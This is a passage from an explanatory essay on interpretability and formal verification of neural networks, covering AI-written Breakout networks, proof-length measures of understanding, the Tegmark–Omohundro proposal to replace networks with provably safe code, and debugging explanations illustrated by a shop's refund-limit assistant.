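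AI systems can now do some of this translation without a special method. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks that play the video game Breakout, whose weights AI models wrote directly, without training. Other AI agents then received the weights of a network written by GPT-6 Astra, along with the game's rules and source code, and had to translate the network into Python without running it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't write a strong Breakout network itself, produced a program that matched Astra's network in every game state.

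But that network was a program to begin with. Astra had set only 4% of its weights, typically to values around 10. A network that learned the game by ordinary training used nearly all of its weights, and their typical size was 0.08. The experiment shows that an AI can recover a design that somebody put into the weights, but not that a trained network contains such a design.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

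A translation is useful only if it matches the network. Unlike testing, a proof can establish this for inputs nobody has tried. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used the length of a proof to measure how well people understand a network.

A model that receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works.

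Now suppose we learn that the model gives each number *n* an amount of attention proportional to *e*ⁿ, and returns the number that gets the most attention in total. Call the largest number *m*. If *m* − 1 isn't in the list, the smaller numbers together get at most 3 × *e*⁻² ≈ 0.41 times as much attention as *m*, so the model must return *m*. This one calculation covers 93.9% of all inputs, so the model's accuracy is at least 93.9%.

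A slightly longer proof does better. One copy of *m* − 1 gets 0.37 times as much attention as *m*, two copies get 0.74, and three get 1.10. The model therefore fails only when the list contains *m* once and *m* − 1 three times. There are 252 such lists out of 16.8 million, so a few lines of arithmetic show that the accuracy is 99.998%, without running the model on every list.

Real weights don't follow such a neat rule. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs for small transformers that find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The biggest obstacle was noise in the weights that no explanation covered. If 1,000 small terms are each off by 0.01 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.3. A short proof can't rely on the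 errors cancelling, so it has to allow for an error of 10, which may make the guarantee worthless.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later used such proofs to compare explanations of small networks trained on a problem in abstract algebra. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations had looked reasonable but gave no useful guarantee. Requiring a proof is a much stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds right, but nobody has come close to a useful proof of this kind for a large language model.

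### Verified code in place of the network

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the most ambitious proposal for translation. They want to use neural networks to discover how to do something, then replace them with ordinary code that comes with a proof of safety. People would write down what the code must and must not do. AI systems would extract the code from the network and look for the proof, and a simple program would check the proof before any computer ran the code. Tegmark also worked on MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues present as a modest first step towards automating the extraction.

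The proposal relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. The people in charge would have to trust only the checker and their own list of requirements. They wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the code and the proof, or even understand the code. This partly answers the objection that code extracted from a large model would be too long for anyone to read.

Size is still a problem for the extraction. A language model's answers depend on an enormous number of facts, habits of speech and rules of thumb. If no compact program underlies them, the translation would be as large and tangled as the network. Proving anything about it would be just as hard, because translation doesn't remove the noise that stopped Gross and colleagues.

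A shorter program would leave things out, as sparse autoencoders already do, and one made only from the parts that people can explain might leave out even more. A program for a narrow job such as adding numbers could avoid losing anything, but when an assistant is talking to a customer who is upset about a broken sofa, the parts people can't explain could be most of what makes it useful.

The hardest part may be deciding what to prove. Suppose the shop proves that its code never approves a refund of more than $200. A customer asks for three refunds of $90 and gets $270. The proof is correct, but the shop still loses money because its requirement didn't cover repeated requests. The shop can add them, but a requirement that the assistant never mislead anyone would need a precise definition of misleading that accounts for what each customer already believes. Requirements about the physical world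 are difficult for a similar reason, since a proof can cover only a mathematical description of the world, which may be wrong. Even an AI that could find any proof wouldn't solve these problems.

The proposal fits best where people can state the requirement exactly. For the shop, that again means keeping `can_approve` in ordinary code and letting the model only propose refunds. The shop could then prove that no payment goes out unless `can_approve` allows it, whatever the model writes. This wouldn't require translating the model, but it would prove nothing about how the model talks to customers.

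### Explanations good enough for debugging

Engineers fix large programs without proving them correct or understanding every line, so they may not need proof or complete understanding to fix a network either. A debuggable explanation would let them find the mechanism behind a fault, change it, and confirm that the change works on a clearly defined set of inputs. Such an explanation can consist of many partial descriptions, each exact for the inputs it covers, even if no single clean program describes the whole network.

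For the refund limit, the shop might choose requests for whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $1,000, made between 1 and 365 days after the purchase, in any of 20 fixed wordings. That makes 7.3 million messages. If a researcher thinks a certain group of neurons compares the amount with the limit, the shop can search these messages for a counterexample, such as a large refund that the assistant refuses while those neurons are inactive. If it finds one, another mechanism must be involved.

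The researcher then edits the neurons to lower the limit to $150. The shop runs all 7.3 million messages again to check that the assistant now refuses everything above $150 and that its other decisions haven't changed, which amounts to a proof for these messages.

This also makes it less of a problem that many explanations can fit the same network. If two explanations suggest different edits, the shop can try both and keep whichever passes. A backup mechanism that still applies the old limit would show up as a failure if it affects at least one of the messages.

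If customers can add even ten tokens in their own words, there are far too many possible messages to run every one through the network. The shop would then need a proof that covers many messages at once, and standard attention is especially hard for today's proof tools to handle. Developers could design networks with simpler parts to make such proofs easier, but they would have to show that these networks are still good enough to use.

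The guarantee also covers only the chosen set of messages. It wouldn't apply to a customer who writes in Portuguese, or one who asks for $90 three times, unless somebody had thought to include those cases.
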